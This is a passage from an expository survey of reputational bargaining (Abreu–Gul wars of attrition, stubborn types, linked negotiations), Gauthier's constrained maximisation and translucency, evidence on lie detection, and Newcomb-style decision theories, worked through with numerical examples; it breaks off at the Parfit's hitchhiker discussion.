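In Abreu and Gul's main model, both sides may be stubborn. Two parties divide a surplus of 1 and demand shares a₁ and a₂ that add up to more than 1. If a flexible party lowered its demand, it would reveal that it is flexible and end up in the weak position that Myerson described, getting about as much as if it had accepted the other's demand. So each party can, in effect, only hold out or give in. This is a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to quit.

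Waiting makes a deal worth less, at a rate of r₁ for party 1 and r₂ for party 2. Suppose party i gives in at a rate of λᵢ, so that the chance of its doing so in a short time dt is λᵢ × dt. If party j gives in now, it gets 1 − aᵢ. If it waits, it may get aⱼ instead, which is a₁ + a₂ − 1 more, but delay reduces the value of what it could have had. The expected gain from waiting is λᵢ(a₁ + a₂ − 1)dt and the loss is rⱼ(1 − aᵢ)dt. Party j is willing either to wait or to give in when these are equal, which requires

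λᵢ = rⱼ(1 − aᵢ)/(a₁ + a₂ − 1).

Party i gives in faster when party j is impatient, because an impatient opponent needs a better chance of winning to make waiting worthwhile. Party i's own impatience does not affect the rate at which it gives in.

Only flexible parties ever give in, so the longer a party holds out, the more likely it is to be stubborn. If its opponent initially believes it is stubborn with probability z, that probability after time t is z × e^(λt), where λ is the rate at which the party gives in. Suppose both parties demand 0.6 of the total and both discount rates are 0.1 a month. Each then gives in at a rate of 0.1 × 0.4/0.2 = 0.2 a month. A probability that starts at 10% reaches 27% after five months, 74% after ten, and 100% after eleven and a half.

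### Who gives in at the start

In equilibrium, both parties must become certain of each other's stubbornness at the same moment. If party 2 became certain first and was flexible, it would give in immediately because it could no longer hope to win. Party 1 would foresee this and would not give in shortly before that moment, but then party 2 would have no reason to wait through that period.

If neither party could give in at the start, party i would reach this point after time −ln(zᵢ)/λᵢ. The party that would take longer is the weaker one, and it gives in at the start with some probability. If it doesn't give in, its opponent's belief that it is stubborn jumps, which lets it catch up. Only one party can have a chance of giving in at the start, because otherwise each would gain by waiting an instant to see whether the other did.

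In the same example, suppose party 1 is stubborn with a probability of 0.1 and party 2 with a probability of 0.01. Party 1 would need 11.5 months and party 2 would need 23, so party 2 gives in at once with a probability of 0.9. If it holds out, the probability that it is stubborn rises to 0.01/0.1, or 0.1, the same as party 1's. A flexible party 1 gets 0.6 nine times in ten and otherwise expects 0.4, for an average of 0.58. A flexible party 2 averages 0.40, the same as if it always gave in immediately. A 10% chance of being stubborn is therefore enough to get party 1 almost its whole demand on average.

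If each party has a 0.1 probability of being stubborn, neither gives in at the start, and each flexible party averages 0.40 of the surplus. An equal split at the start would have given each 0.50, so delay destroys a fifth of the value for flexible parties, and very slightly more overall because stubborn parties do a little worse. All pairs eventually agree except the 1% in which both parties are stubborn.

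A party can also strengthen its position by asking for less. Suppose that party 2 demands 0.5 in this last case and party 1 still demands 0.6. Party 1 now has more to lose from delay, so party 2 has to give in at a faster rate (0.5 a month, compared with 0.4 for party 1) to keep party 1 willing to wait. Party 2's reputation therefore grows faster, and party 1 gives in at once with probability 0.37. The lower demand raises party 2's average from 0.40 to 0.44, and party 1's from 0.40 to 0.50.

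### As stubborn types become rare

Reputations grow exponentially, so differences in their growth rates matter more as the starting probabilities shrink. The table continues the example in which party 1 demands 0.6 and party 2 demands 0.5.

| Chance that each party is stubborn | Party 1 gives in at once | Party 1's average | Party 2's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 37% | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 75% | 0.50 | 0.47 |
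| 1 in 1,000,000 | 94% | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The full model has many stubborn types with different demands, and a flexible party begins by choosing one to imitate. The more often flexible parties imitate a type, the less convincing its demand becomes. Abreu and Gul proved that, as a result, the equilibrium distribution of outcomes is unique.

They then let the probability of stubbornness fall towards zero at a similar rate on both sides. If, for every possible share, some stubborn type demands something close to it, delay disappears and party 1 gets r₂/(r₁ + r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the parties' discount rates. Party 1 can secure this share by demanding it. If party 2 asks for more than the remainder, its reputation grows more slowly than party 1's, so when stubborn types are very rare, party 2 almost certainly gives in at once. Party 2 can secure r₁/(r₁ + r₂) in the same way, and the two shares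 add up to the whole surplus, so neither party can get more. If party 2's discount rate is half of party 1's, party 2 gets two-thirds.

Rubinstein's model gives the same division when the parties take turns at short, equal intervals, but unequal intervals change the result. If party 2 takes twice as long as party 1 to make a counteroffer, equally patient parties split the surplus two to one in party 1's favour, even if both delays last only seconds. In Abreu and Gul's model, they would still split it equally. According to Wolitzky, this holds even if one party makes offers a hundred times as often as the other, provided that offers are very frequent relative to the rarity of stubborn types.

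Delay can persist as the probability of stubbornness approaches zero if the parties have few demands to choose from. If 0.6 is the only stubborn demand on each side and the parties are equally patient, they lose a fifth of the surplus however rare stubborn types become. Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel found this kind of loss in a symmetric model in 1995. Abreu and Gul replied that it depends on an exact tie, since any difference in how fast the parties' reputations grow decides who gives in once stubborn types are rare enough. But if party 2's only possible demand were 0.59 instead of 0.60, the probability of stubbornness would have to fall to about 1 in 10⁴¹ before party 1 gave in at once nine times in ten.

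### Long-lived and short-lived opponents

In 1989, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved a stronger guarantee for a party that faces a series of opponents who each play once. If there is any chance that the party is committed to its Stackelberg action, and it is patient enough, it gets nearly the Stackelberg leader's payoff in every Nash equilibrium.

Suppose a responder plays the 100-unit ultimatum game with a new proposer every day. Each proposer knows the history of play, and the first believes there is a 1% chance that the responder is stubborn, meaning that it always refuses less than 80. A proposer who offers 80 keeps 20 for certain, so he will offer less only if he thinks the chance of acceptance is at least 20/99, or about one in five. Each time the responder refuses such an offer, the belief that it is stubborn grows by a factor of at least 99/79, or about 1.25. This can happen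 at most 20 times before proposers offer 80. A flexible responder that is patient enough would give up 20 days' income to get 80 every day afterwards.

The bound depends on each proposer caring only about today. Wolitzky notes that it does not apply to a long-lived opponent, who may hold out now for a better deal later and may have its own reputation to protect. This is why both discount rates appear in Abreu and Gul's formula. But if one party is far more patient than the other, the results are similar to Fudenberg and Levine's, and the patient party gets nearly its greediest possible demand from any flexible opponent.

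Abreu and Gul say their bargaining model makes a single prediction partly because giving in ends the game. In other repeated games, two long-lived players who have revealed that they are flexible can still reward or punish each other in many ways, which usually leaves many equilibria.

### Stubbornness in the laboratory and in the field

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested the model in *Bargaining and reputation* by having subjects state demands and then decide when to give in. The experimenters introduced some obstinate players, and other subjects copied their demands, as the theory predicts. Some subjects instead opened with demands low enough to accommodate an obstinate opponent.

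However, Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser (2026) note in *Reputational Spillovers* that these subjects made more aggressive demands and fought for longer than the model predicts. They take this as a sign that people behave as if stubborn opponents were fairly common. If so, the limiting case in which stubborn types are very rare may be a poor guide to practice. In eBay data they cite, only about a third of negotiations ended in immediate agreement, and many ended with no deal.

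Wolitzky describes a more basic mismatch between Abreu and Gul's model and real negotiations. Field studies have found that strikes become longer and more frequent when there is more uncertainty about private information, as models with incomplete information predict. But one side rarely gives in completely, and negotiators often split the difference. In Abreu and Gul's model, flexible parties never haggle after stating their demands, because even a small concession would reveal that they are flexible.

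Deadlines may explain some of the observed pattern. Jack Fanning added an uncertain deadline to the model in 2016 and found that agreements cluster at the start and again near the deadline.

### One reputation in two negotiations

A reputation for stubbornness can also be a disadvantage when it applies to several negotiations at once. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser studied a central party that bargains with two others at the same time, such as an indebted government with two groups of creditors. Everyone sees each concession, and the central party is either stubborn in both negotiations or flexible in both. If it gives in to one opponent, it reveals that it is flexible, so it has to settle with the other too.

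Suppose each creditor thinks there is a 5% chance that the government is stubborn, while the government thinks there is a 10% chance that the large creditor is stubborn and a 1% chance that the small one is. If the two negotiations were separate and all parties made equal demands and were equally patient, there would be an 80% chance that the small creditor would give in to the government at once, and a 50% chance that the government would give in to the large creditor at once.

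When the negotiations are linked, the large creditor can wait at first while the government and the small creditor compete. If the government gives in to the small creditor now, it loses the chance of winning against the large one, so it needs a better reason to wait. The small creditor provides that reason by conceding faster than it would in a separate negotiation. Conceding faster builds the small creditor's reputation, so it has to give in less often at the very start, and the government may have to give in instead. Compared with separate negotiations, the government and the large creditor are worse off and the small creditor is better off. The small creditor gains more when the government has more at stake with the large creditor.

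The government, as the central party, loses from linking the negotiations only when its reputation for stubbornness lies between those of its two opponents. This loss persists even as stubborn types become rare, if the ratios between the three parties' probabilities of being stubborn stay the same. If the government has the strongest reputation, linking the negotiations changes nothing. If it has the weakest, its total payoff is unchanged, but the opponent with the stronger reputation loses and the other gains.

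### Which stubborn types to assume

Economists who use these models have to choose which stubborn types to include. Pei objects that modellers assume how these types behave instead of deriving it, and that the flexible party's behaviour is sensitive to this assumption. Partly for this reason, all the sellers in his *Trust and Betrayals* respond to incentives. Abreu and Gul accept that one could make a related criticism of their own theory, that it lets a marginal feature, slight irrationality, determine the whole outcome. They criticise Rubinstein's theory for doing the same with the slight impatience between offers.

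They also give an example in which a certain kind of stubborn type undoes their result. Suppose party 1's stubborn type demands 60 out of 100 but would secretly accept 48, and two flexible parties would normally split the surplus equally. If party 2 offers 48, the stubborn type accepts, while a flexible party 1 refuses, which reveals that it is flexible, and then gets about 50. Lowering a demand is then no longer the same as giving in, and the war of attrition breaks down. A type that insists on 60 until a certain date and then accepts anything causes a similar problem, because a flexible opponent may find it worth waiting for that date.

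Kambe responded by removing the list of types. In his model, both bargainers can name any demand, and each then has a small probability of becoming so attached to it that it cannot accept less. A stubborn party's demand is therefore one it chose while still flexible. As the probability of attachment falls to zero at the same rate on both sides, delay disappears and the parties again divide the surplus according to their patience. The modeler no longer has to decide which demands to include, but the model still assumes that an attached party never softens. The result also depends on the parties choosing their demands before they learn whether they are stubborn. If stubborn parties already know that they are, flexible parties can end up with any feasible payoff and with delays of any length, even when stubborn parties are very rare.

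A dispute over a single stubborn type shows how much can depend on these assumptions. Pei and Vairo (2023), in *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption*, consider a buyer who does not know the seller's cost. Suppose the object is worth 100 to the buyer and costs the seller either 20 or 60. If the buyer knew the cost and both were equally patient, the price would be halfway between cost and value, at 60 or 80. The buyer makes the first offer and has two sensible choices:

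- An offer of 80 leads either seller to agree at once and leaves the buyer 20.
- An offer of 60 leads the low-cost seller to agree at once and leaves the buyer 40. The high-cost seller would gain nothing by accepting, so he can hold out indefinitely. He demands 100, and the buyer eventually gives in and gets nothing.

The buyer therefore prefers to offer 60 if the chance of a low cost is above one-half. Delay has to be long enough to stop the low-cost seller from demanding 100 as well. That seller makes 40 by accepting 60 and would make 80 by selling at 100, so delay must destroy half the value of the later sale. This loss remains even when there are almost no stubborn types. The loss can also discourage a seller from adopting a technology that would lower his cost.

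This result requires a stubborn type that demands the entire surplus and others that demand nearly all of it. Fanning's 2023 model excludes the type that demands everything, and he found that delay disappears if the seller's possible costs are also close enough together. Pei and Vairo argue for including it because a bargainer should be able to build a reputation for any demand that it never changes. They add that Abreu and Gul's original result survives the addition of this type, and that their own survives the addition of any other type with a constant demand, though they admit that their result does not allow for types whose demands change over time. Their defence is reasonable, but the prediction of delay still depends partly on whether sellers might insist on a price at which the buyer gains nothing, which would be hard to establish from data if such sellers are extremely rare.

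Others have tried to explain where stubborn types come from. Dilip Abreu and Rajiv Sethi used an evolutionary model in 2003, and Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz showed in 2016 how some types could arise from uncertainty about payoffs. In 2012, Wolitzky instead asked how much a bargainer can guarantee itself if it knows only that its opponent will play a best response to some belief about the bargainer. The best posture is a demand that rises over time to compensate for delay. If the opponent thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the bargainer is committed to that posture, the bargainer can guarantee itself about 13% of the surplus. The guarantee shrinks towards zero as the probability does, but much more slowly.

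## Dispositions that others can partly read

A party gains a reputation for stubbornness as opponents watch it hold out, but sometimes they can tell what it is like before it acts, from its manner, its history or what its colleagues let slip. The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that this can benefit trustworthy parties as well as stubborn ones. If people can read each other well enough, he argued, even a purely self-interested person does better to become someone who keeps agreements that nobody can enforce.

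### An exchange of caps

Gauthier's test case is a prisoner's dilemma that two parties play only once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives a simple example. Bill has a blue cap and Rose has a red one, and each prefers the other's colour. Each decides separately whether to hand over their cap or keep it. Suppose each values the other's cap at twice their own, and having both caps is worth 1. The payoffs, with Bill's first, are as follows.

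| | Rose hands over | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Bill hands over | 2/3, 2/3 | 0, 1 |
| Bill keeps | 1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

Bill and Rose each get 1/3 more by keeping their own cap, whatever the other does. They therefore both keep their caps and get 1/3 each, although an exchange would have given them 2/3 each. Agreeing to exchange doesn't help, because each would still gain by breaking the agreement. Thomas Hobbes attributed this objection to a character he called the Foole, and *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) describes how Gauthier built his argument on Hobbes's reply.

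Gauthier asked which disposition, or settled tendency to act a certain way, would serve a person best in such cases. A straightforward maximiser always chooses the action that brings him the most, so he keeps his cap. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, and otherwise acts like a straightforward maximiser. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, stresses that the constrained maximiser compares the expected result of cooperating with what she would get if nobody cooperated, not with what she could get by cheating. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that Bill will hand over his cap, handing over hers is worth 0.4 on average. That is more than the 1/3 she would get if nobody cooperated, so she hands it over, even though keeping it would be worth 0.73 on average.

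### How well others must be able to tell

The value of each disposition depends on whether other people can recognise it. They can only guess the disposition of an opaque agent but can always identify that of a transparent one. Gauthier thought people were translucent, meaning that others can read their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly.

Among transparent agents, constrained maximisers exchange caps with each other and never lose to anyone else. Straightforward maximisers get 1/3 from everybody, because nobody trusts them. An agent therefore does better as a constrained maximiser if it has any chance of meeting another one.

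Suppose agents are translucent, meaning that others can partly read their dispositions. Mutual cooperation gives each party u″, and mutual defection gives each u′. A party who defects against a cooperator gets 1, and the cooperator gets 0. A share r of the population are constrained maximisers. Two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, the hit rate. A constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward maximiser for a cooperator with probability f, the false acceptance rate.

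Everyone can expect at least u′ except when somebody cheats them. A constrained maximiser gains u″ − u′ above that level if she meets another of her kind and they recognise each other, which happens with probability rp. She loses u′ if she meets a straightforward maximiser and trusts him, which happens with probability (1 − r)f. On average she gets

u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)fu′.

A straightforward maximiser gains 1 − u′ when he meets a constrained one who trusts him, so he gets

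u′ + rf(1 − u′).

The first amount is larger than the second if

p/f > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)].

The first term on the right is always above 1, because cheating has a higher payoff than cooperating. Opaque agents, for whom p and f are equal, therefore never meet the condition. With the payoffs from the cap exchange, the right-hand side simplifies to (1 + r)/r.

| Share of the population that is constrained | p/f must exceed | If p is 90%, f must be below |
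|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 8% |
| 25% | 5 | 18% |
| 50% | 3 | 30% |
| 90% | 2.1 | 43% |

Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers and p is 0.9. If f is 0.2, constrained maximisers average 0.45 and straightforward ones 0.40. If f is 0.4, constrained maximisers average 0.42 and straightforward ones 0.47, so being straightforward is better.

Gauthier assumed that when two constrained maximisers fail to recognise each other, both defect. But Rose might recognise Bill while Bill misjudges Rose, and then she hands over her cap and gets nothing. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, added this accidental exploitation to the argument. It doesn't change the condition in the cap exchange if p is the chance that each party separately recognises the other. One party gets 1 and the other gets 0, and their average of 1/2 equals the average of the payoffs from mutual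 cooperation and mutual defection. With other payoffs the condition would change.

### Two cooperators who wait for each other

Even players who recognise each other's dispositions perfectly may fail to cooperate. Suppose Bill and Rose are both constrained maximisers and both know it. Each will hand over their cap if they expect the other to do the same. Both could hand over their caps or both could keep them, and either outcome would fit their dispositions. Jordan Howard Sobel, Richmond Campbell and others raised this problem, and Mintoff compares it to two people who each wait for the other to make the first move.

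One could instead define a constrained maximiser as someone who cooperates with anybody she believes to be a constrained maximiser. Two of them would then always cooperate, but the definition is circular, so nobody can use it to work out what to look for. Campbell suggested looking for a different trait, the readiness to return cooperation when moving second. If Bill can see that Rose would hand over her cap after receiving his, and Rose can see the same in Bill, they can recognise each other without first predicting what the other will choose now. This repairs the argument, but it requires people to judge how someone would behave in a situation that has not arisen.

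Gauthier also compared only two dispositions, and a third may do better than either. Peter Danielson, who modelled dispositions as computer programs that can read each other, favoured what he called reciprocal cooperation. A reciprocal cooperator cooperates only if the other party would cooperate in response to cooperation and defect in response to defection. It therefore cooperates with constrained maximisers and other reciprocal cooperators but cheats unconditional cooperators, getting 1 from them in the cap exchange where a constrained maximiser gets 2/3. Even among transparent agents, constrained maximisation is the best disposition only in some populations.

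### When everyone can choose a disposition

The calculation takes r as given. This is reasonable for one newcomer joining a large population with settled habits. Franssen argued that it is reasonable only in that case, and only if the others follow rules instead of choosing rationally. If everyone is choosing a disposition, each person's best choice depends on what the others choose.

Suppose p is 0.8 and f is 0.2 in the cap exchange. The ratio of p to f is 4, so constrained people do better on average than straightforward ones only if more than a third of the population is constrained. If everyone is constrained, each averages 0.60, and anyone who switched to being straightforward would average 0.47, so nobody wants to switch. But if everyone is straightforward, nobody gains by being the first to switch. Rational people could end up in either situation, depending on what they expect of each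 other.

A constrained maximiser in a mostly straightforward population can at least avoid losses by being careful about when she cooperates. If only 20% of people are constrained, someone who looks constrained will cooperate just 40% of the time. Cooperating with that person is worth 0.27 on average, less than the 1/3 from mutual defection, so by Gauthier's definition she refuses. She then does only as well as her straightforward neighbours, so they have no reason to copy her.

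Gauthier called the choice among dispositions a "heuristic device" for showing which disposition serves a person's interests, so he might answer that he was not describing an actual choice. Mintoff thinks the difficulty would remain in another form. Gauthier insists that each party in the prisoner's dilemma must take account of how the other is reasoning, so it seems inconsistent to hold other people's dispositions fixed when asking which one is best to have. The objection shows that self-interest alone may not lead a population to become constrained maximisers. It does not show that constraint is irrational, since a population of constrained maximisers is stable if its members read each other well enough.

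### Looking trustworthy without being so

It is still better to seem constrained but be straightforward. The false acceptance rate in Gauthier's condition is an average, and a good actor may fool people much more often. Suppose everyone else is constrained, p is 0.9 and f is 0.3. An honest person averages 0.63, an ordinary cheat 0.53, and a cheat who fools people half the time 0.67. In this population, cheating does better than honesty for anyone whom others trust more than half as often as they trust a real cooperator.

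If talented cheats multiply, the share of constrained people falls and the required ratio rises, which tempts less talented people to cheat too. Gauthier replied that constrained maximisers have a strong reason to get better at detecting others, because they cannot benefit from constraint without doing so. But cheats have just as strong a reason to improve their acting. Whether constraint survives depends on which side can improve more easily, and the argument from rationality cannot show which side that is.

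### Why cooperate once trusted?

Suppose Rose has become a constrained maximiser, and Bill has recognised this and already posted his cap. She would now gain by keeping hers, so is it still rational for her to send it? The same question arises for Derek Parfit's hitchhiker, whom a driver will rescue from the desert only if the driver can tell that he will pay afterwards. It may be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it, just as it could be rational to take a pill that makes one behave irrationally for an hour.

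Gauthier argued in 1986 that a choice is rational if it expresses a disposition that it is rational to have. Critics asked what such a disposition could be. If it is a mechanism that forces Rose to send her cap, she does not really choose to send it, so there is no choice to call rational. If it changes her preferences so that she wants to keep her agreement with Bill, she is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (McClennen 2009) discusses Gauthier's view alongside a third possibility, that Rose is free to cheat but sticks to her plan. A resolute chooser does this because she can see that people who always reconsider their plans do worse by their own standards. That explains why she would like to be resolute, but a critic can still reply that, once Bill's cap is in the post, she could have both caps by breaking her resolution this once.

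Gauthier had applied the same reasoning to threats. In a 1984 article on nuclear deterrence, he argued that if it is rational to form the intention to retaliate, it is rational to carry it out when deterrence fails. He changed his mind in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), which argued that a person should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never adopted it. Rose meets this condition when she sends her cap, because she gets 2/3 instead of the 1/3 she would have had if Bill had not trusted her.

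Carrying out a failed threat does not pass the revised test. Suppose the responder in the ultimatum game has threatened to refuse anything below 80, and the proposer offers 20 anyway. Refusing would leave her with nothing, while a responder who had made no threat would have received at least 1. Under the test, she should therefore accept the 20, and a proposer who knows she follows it can ignore her threats while trusting her promises. Readable agents of this kind could make agreements without enforcement, but they could not use their readability to become Stackelberg leaders as a stubborn responder does.

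Gauthier revised his theory again in 2013, replacing constrained maximisation with what he called Pareto-optimisation. Parties who reason this way look for an outcome in which no one could do better without someone else doing worse, instead of each choosing a best response to the other.

### Players who think their intentions may leak

*Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) avoids the question of why anyone should act on a disposition. In one of its examples, two firms are each deciding whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small gain, being sued brings a large loss, and both firms would be better off if neither sued. Each firm must first discuss its decision with its board, and the decision may leak. Suppose that suing gains a firm 1, being sued loses it 20, and the chance of a leak is 10%. If a firm expects its rival to sue only after hearing of the plan, suing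 brings a gain of 1 and an average loss of 2, so the firm does better not to sue. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries might both benefit from spying on each other.

Standard game theory assumes that a player who considers changing her strategy expects everyone else's strategy to stay the same. Halpern and Pass drop this assumption and give each player beliefs about how others would act if she switched. She is rational if, given those beliefs, no switch would leave her better off. She needs no self-restraint to cooperate if she believes that cheating would leave her worse off.

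Since these beliefs could take almost any form, rationality alone rules out much less than usual. Halpern and Pass proved that it rules out only strategies that are minimax dominated, meaning that another strategy's worst payoff is higher than their best, and those that become minimax dominated once others have been removed. Cooperation is not ruled out in the cap exchange, because its best payoff is 2/3 and the worst payoff from keeping the cap is 1/3. In the Nash demand game no strategy is ruled out, since any demand could leave the party making it with zero. Translucency makes cooperation possible, but predicting it requires more information about what people believe.

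Capraro and Halpern (2014), in *Translucent Players*, supplied that information for several games. In their prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a party c and gives the other party b, which is larger. A player who intends to cooperate thinks the other will cooperate with probability β. If he decides to defect instead, he thinks the other will notice with probability α and defect too. Cooperating is worth βb − c to him on average, and defecting is worth (1 − α)βb. He therefore cooperates if

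αβb ≥ c.

The firms in the earlier example meet this condition because each is certain that the other would otherwise cooperate, so β is 1. In the cap exchange, b is twice c, so αβ must be at least one-half. A player who thinks the other is 80% likely to cooperate must believe she has at least a 62.5% chance of noticing if he changes his mind. If b is ten times c, a 12.5% chance is enough.

This reasoning works only if the other party can still react. If Bill has already sent his cap and Rose knows it, then α is zero and she keeps hers, unless she accepts Gauthier's argument or feels morally obliged to send it.

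### Comparison with experiments

Many people cooperate in laboratory games that they play once with a stranger, although each would earn more by defecting. Capraro and Halpern listed six regularities in this behaviour and showed that their model predicts all of them if α and β vary widely from person to person.

In the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, cooperation becomes more common as its benefit (b) rises relative to its cost (c). If α and β were spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1, the condition would hold for 15% of people when b is twice c and for 67% when b is ten times c. In one experiment where b was ten times c, close to 80% of participants cooperated.

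Group size is a harder test of the model because its effect varies from game to game. In a public goods game, each member can pay into a pool that grows and is then shared equally. People contribute more in larger groups, and the model predicts this because more people might notice a potential cheat and stop contributing. If each dollar paid in returns 50 cents to every member, αβ has to be at least 1/3 in a group of four but only 1/9 in a group of ten. When firms compete on price, however, a high price earns nothing unless every rival also charges it, so the model predicts less cooperation with more firms, as experimenters have found.

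The model could also explain a result that Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky published in 1992, in which 90% of subjects defected when they knew what the other player had chosen, but only 63% did when they didn't know. The reason would be that a player who already knows the other's choice has no reason to fear that his own intentions will change it.

These successes don't establish that people cooperate for this reason. Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2002 that players care about the group's total payoff and about whoever ends up worst off, and Capraro and Halpern acknowledge that this proposal predicts the same six regularities. The subjects in most of these experiments were anonymous and played over computers, so the true value of α was zero. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people carry over beliefs from everyday life, where others often notice. In a revised version of the paper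 (2016), they cite a finding by Thomas Gilovich and colleagues that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies. They note that nobody has yet measured α directly, and they expect that cooperation has several causes.

### How readable people are

Capraro and Halpern's explanation requires only that people believe others can read them, while Gauthier's argument requires that others really can. The largest body of evidence on whether they can comes from experiments in which people judge whether strangers are lying, without special training or equipment. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of 206 reports, covering 24,483 judges, in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006). On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They correctly identified 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies.

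As a rough illustration, suppose each party in a prisoner's dilemma says that it will cooperate, and the other judges this statement as accurately as the average subject did. Honest cooperators are then believed 61% of the time (p = 0.61) and cheats 53% of the time (f = 0.53). The ratio of p to f is 1.15, but the cap exchange requires a ratio above 2 even if almost everyone is constrained. If half the population is constrained, the benefit of cooperation would have to be more than 14 times its cost for constraint to be the better choice. Capraro and Halpern's condition gives a similar figure. Lying lowers a speaker's chance of being believed by 8 percentage points, so a player with accurate beliefs would cooperate only if the benefit were at least 12.5 times the cost.

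Psychologists disagree about what the 54% figure means. Bond and DePaulo did not regard it as negligible, because the ability to tell lies from truths, measured against the variation between judges, was slightly larger than the typical effect in social psychology. Other researchers object that the lies in most of these experiments were trivial, so the liars had little reason to feel guilt or fear. Maureen O'Sullivan and colleagues reported in 2009 that police officers were significantly more accurate when the liars had a lot at stake. But higher stakes could also make honest people harder to recognise, since Bond and DePaulo found that speakers looked more deceptive when they were motivated to be believed.

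Bond and DePaulo's second analysis, in 2008, is more troubling for Gauthier. They found that people hardly differ in their ability to detect lies, and that the best judges did no better than luck would explain. Speakers differed much more in credibility, and some seemed credible whether or not they were telling the truth. This suggests that constrained maximisers may not be able to get much better at detection, while some straightforward maximisers are naturally better at deceiving them.

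But judging one statement by a stranger is a narrower task than judging someone's character. In a study published in 1993, Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan had small groups talk for half an hour before playing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They reported that the subjects predicted each other's choices substantially better than chance. People who deal with each other in business usually know more about each other than these subjects did, including how the other party has treated former partners. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, firms and countries may be more transparent than individuals because they may have to deliberate in public.

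## Fallible predictors and the choice of decision theory

Anyone who judges whether a stranger will keep a promise is making a prediction, and usually has to act on it before the stranger chooses. The stranger's choice cannot change that prediction. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent in the stranger's position should ignore the prediction or act as though it still depended on the choice. Their answers come from different decision theories, which are rules for choosing an action based on what an agent believes and wants.

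### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known test case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe a version with a fallible predictor. An agent faces a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The predictor, who has been right 99% of the time, put the million in box B only if she expected the agent to leave box A behind, and she has already gone. The agent can take box B alone (one-boxing) or take both boxes (two-boxing).

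Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news. Someone who one-boxes has a 99% chance of finding the million, which is worth $990,000 on average. Someone who two-boxes has a 1% chance of finding it and also gets the $1,000, for an average of $11,000. In general, if the predictor is right with probability a, one-boxing is better news when

a × 1,000,000 > (1 − a) × 1,000,000 + 1,000,

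which means that a must be above 0.5005. A predictor who is right 50.05% of the time is barely better than a coin toss, but anything above that is enough to make an evidential agent one-box.

Causal decision theory judges an action only by what it would cause. Whether or not the million is already in the box, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more, so a causal agent two-boxes however accurate the predictor is. If it could commit to one-boxing before the prediction, it would, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill the box. With a 99% accurate predictor, a causal agent would pay up to $979,000 for such a commitment.

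Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a third theory, functional decision theory. It treats a choice as the output of a decision procedure, and the agent chooses the output that would lead to the best result, taking into account everything that runs or models that procedure. They compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that are both adding 6,288 and 1,048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who imagines one giving a different answer should imagine the other giving that answer too. A functional agent therefore imagines the prediction changing with its choice, and one-boxes at the same levels of predictor accuracy as an evidential agent.

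Evidential and functional agents choose differently when a correlation does not come from a prediction. In a standard example, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a desire to smoke and cancer. An evidential agent refrains from smoking because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. Causal and functional agents smoke because the lesion does not depend on anyone's reasoning.

Updateless decision theory, a close relative of functional decision theory, chooses a policy, which is a plan for what to do after each possible observation. It judges the policy by the probabilities the agent assigned before observing anything. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of their own functional theory that also chooses policies, though they think this matters only in some problems with several agents. Updateless and functional agents act alike in the examples below.

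### A driver who may misjudge

Parfit's hitchhiker faces a similar problem with a more ordinary predictor. A driver will rescue her from the desert only if he believes she will pay him in town, and nobody can enforce the payment. Suppose her life is worth V to her and the fare is c. The driver recognises payers with probability p (the hit rate) and mistakes non-payers for payers with probability f (the false acceptance rate).

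A payer averages p(V − c), because she pays whenever he rescues her. A non-payer averages fV. Being a payer is therefore better when

(p − f)V > pc.

If V is 1,000,000, c is 1,000, p is 0.9 and f is 0.3, payers average 899,100 and non-payers 300,000. If the driver's p stays at 0.9, being a payer is better as long as f is below about 0.899. Gauthier's condition for the cap exchange required p to be more than twice f. The condition here is weaker because a rescue is worth a thousand times its price. Even the average subject in the lie-detection experiments would be a good enough judge for any traveller who valued her life at more than 7.6 times the fare.

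The driver also has to find it worthwhile to stop. If the trip costs him k, the probability that an apparent payer will pay must be at least k/c, which is one in ten when k is 100. Suppose that 36 out of every 1,000 travellers are payers. About 32 of them look like payers, and so do 289 of the 964 non-payers, so one apparent payer in ten pays. The driver therefore stops only if at least about 3.6% of travellers are payers. If there are fewer, he leaves everyone in the desert, and being a payer brings no advantage.

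Payers also lose their advantage if they make up more than about 44% of travellers. Even those who look like non-payers are then likely enough to pay that the driver gains by stopping for them, so he picks up everybody, and non-payers end up 1,000 better off than payers. If travellers tended to copy whichever type did better, and the share of payers started above 3.6%, it would settle at about 44%.

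### What each theory advises in the desert and in town

In the desert, all three theories recommend signing a binding contract to pay, if one is available. Without one, the traveller can only say that she will pay and let the driver judge whether she means it. The online encyclopedia entry *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, on Arbital, works out what happens to each kind of agent when the driver is an expert at reading faces.

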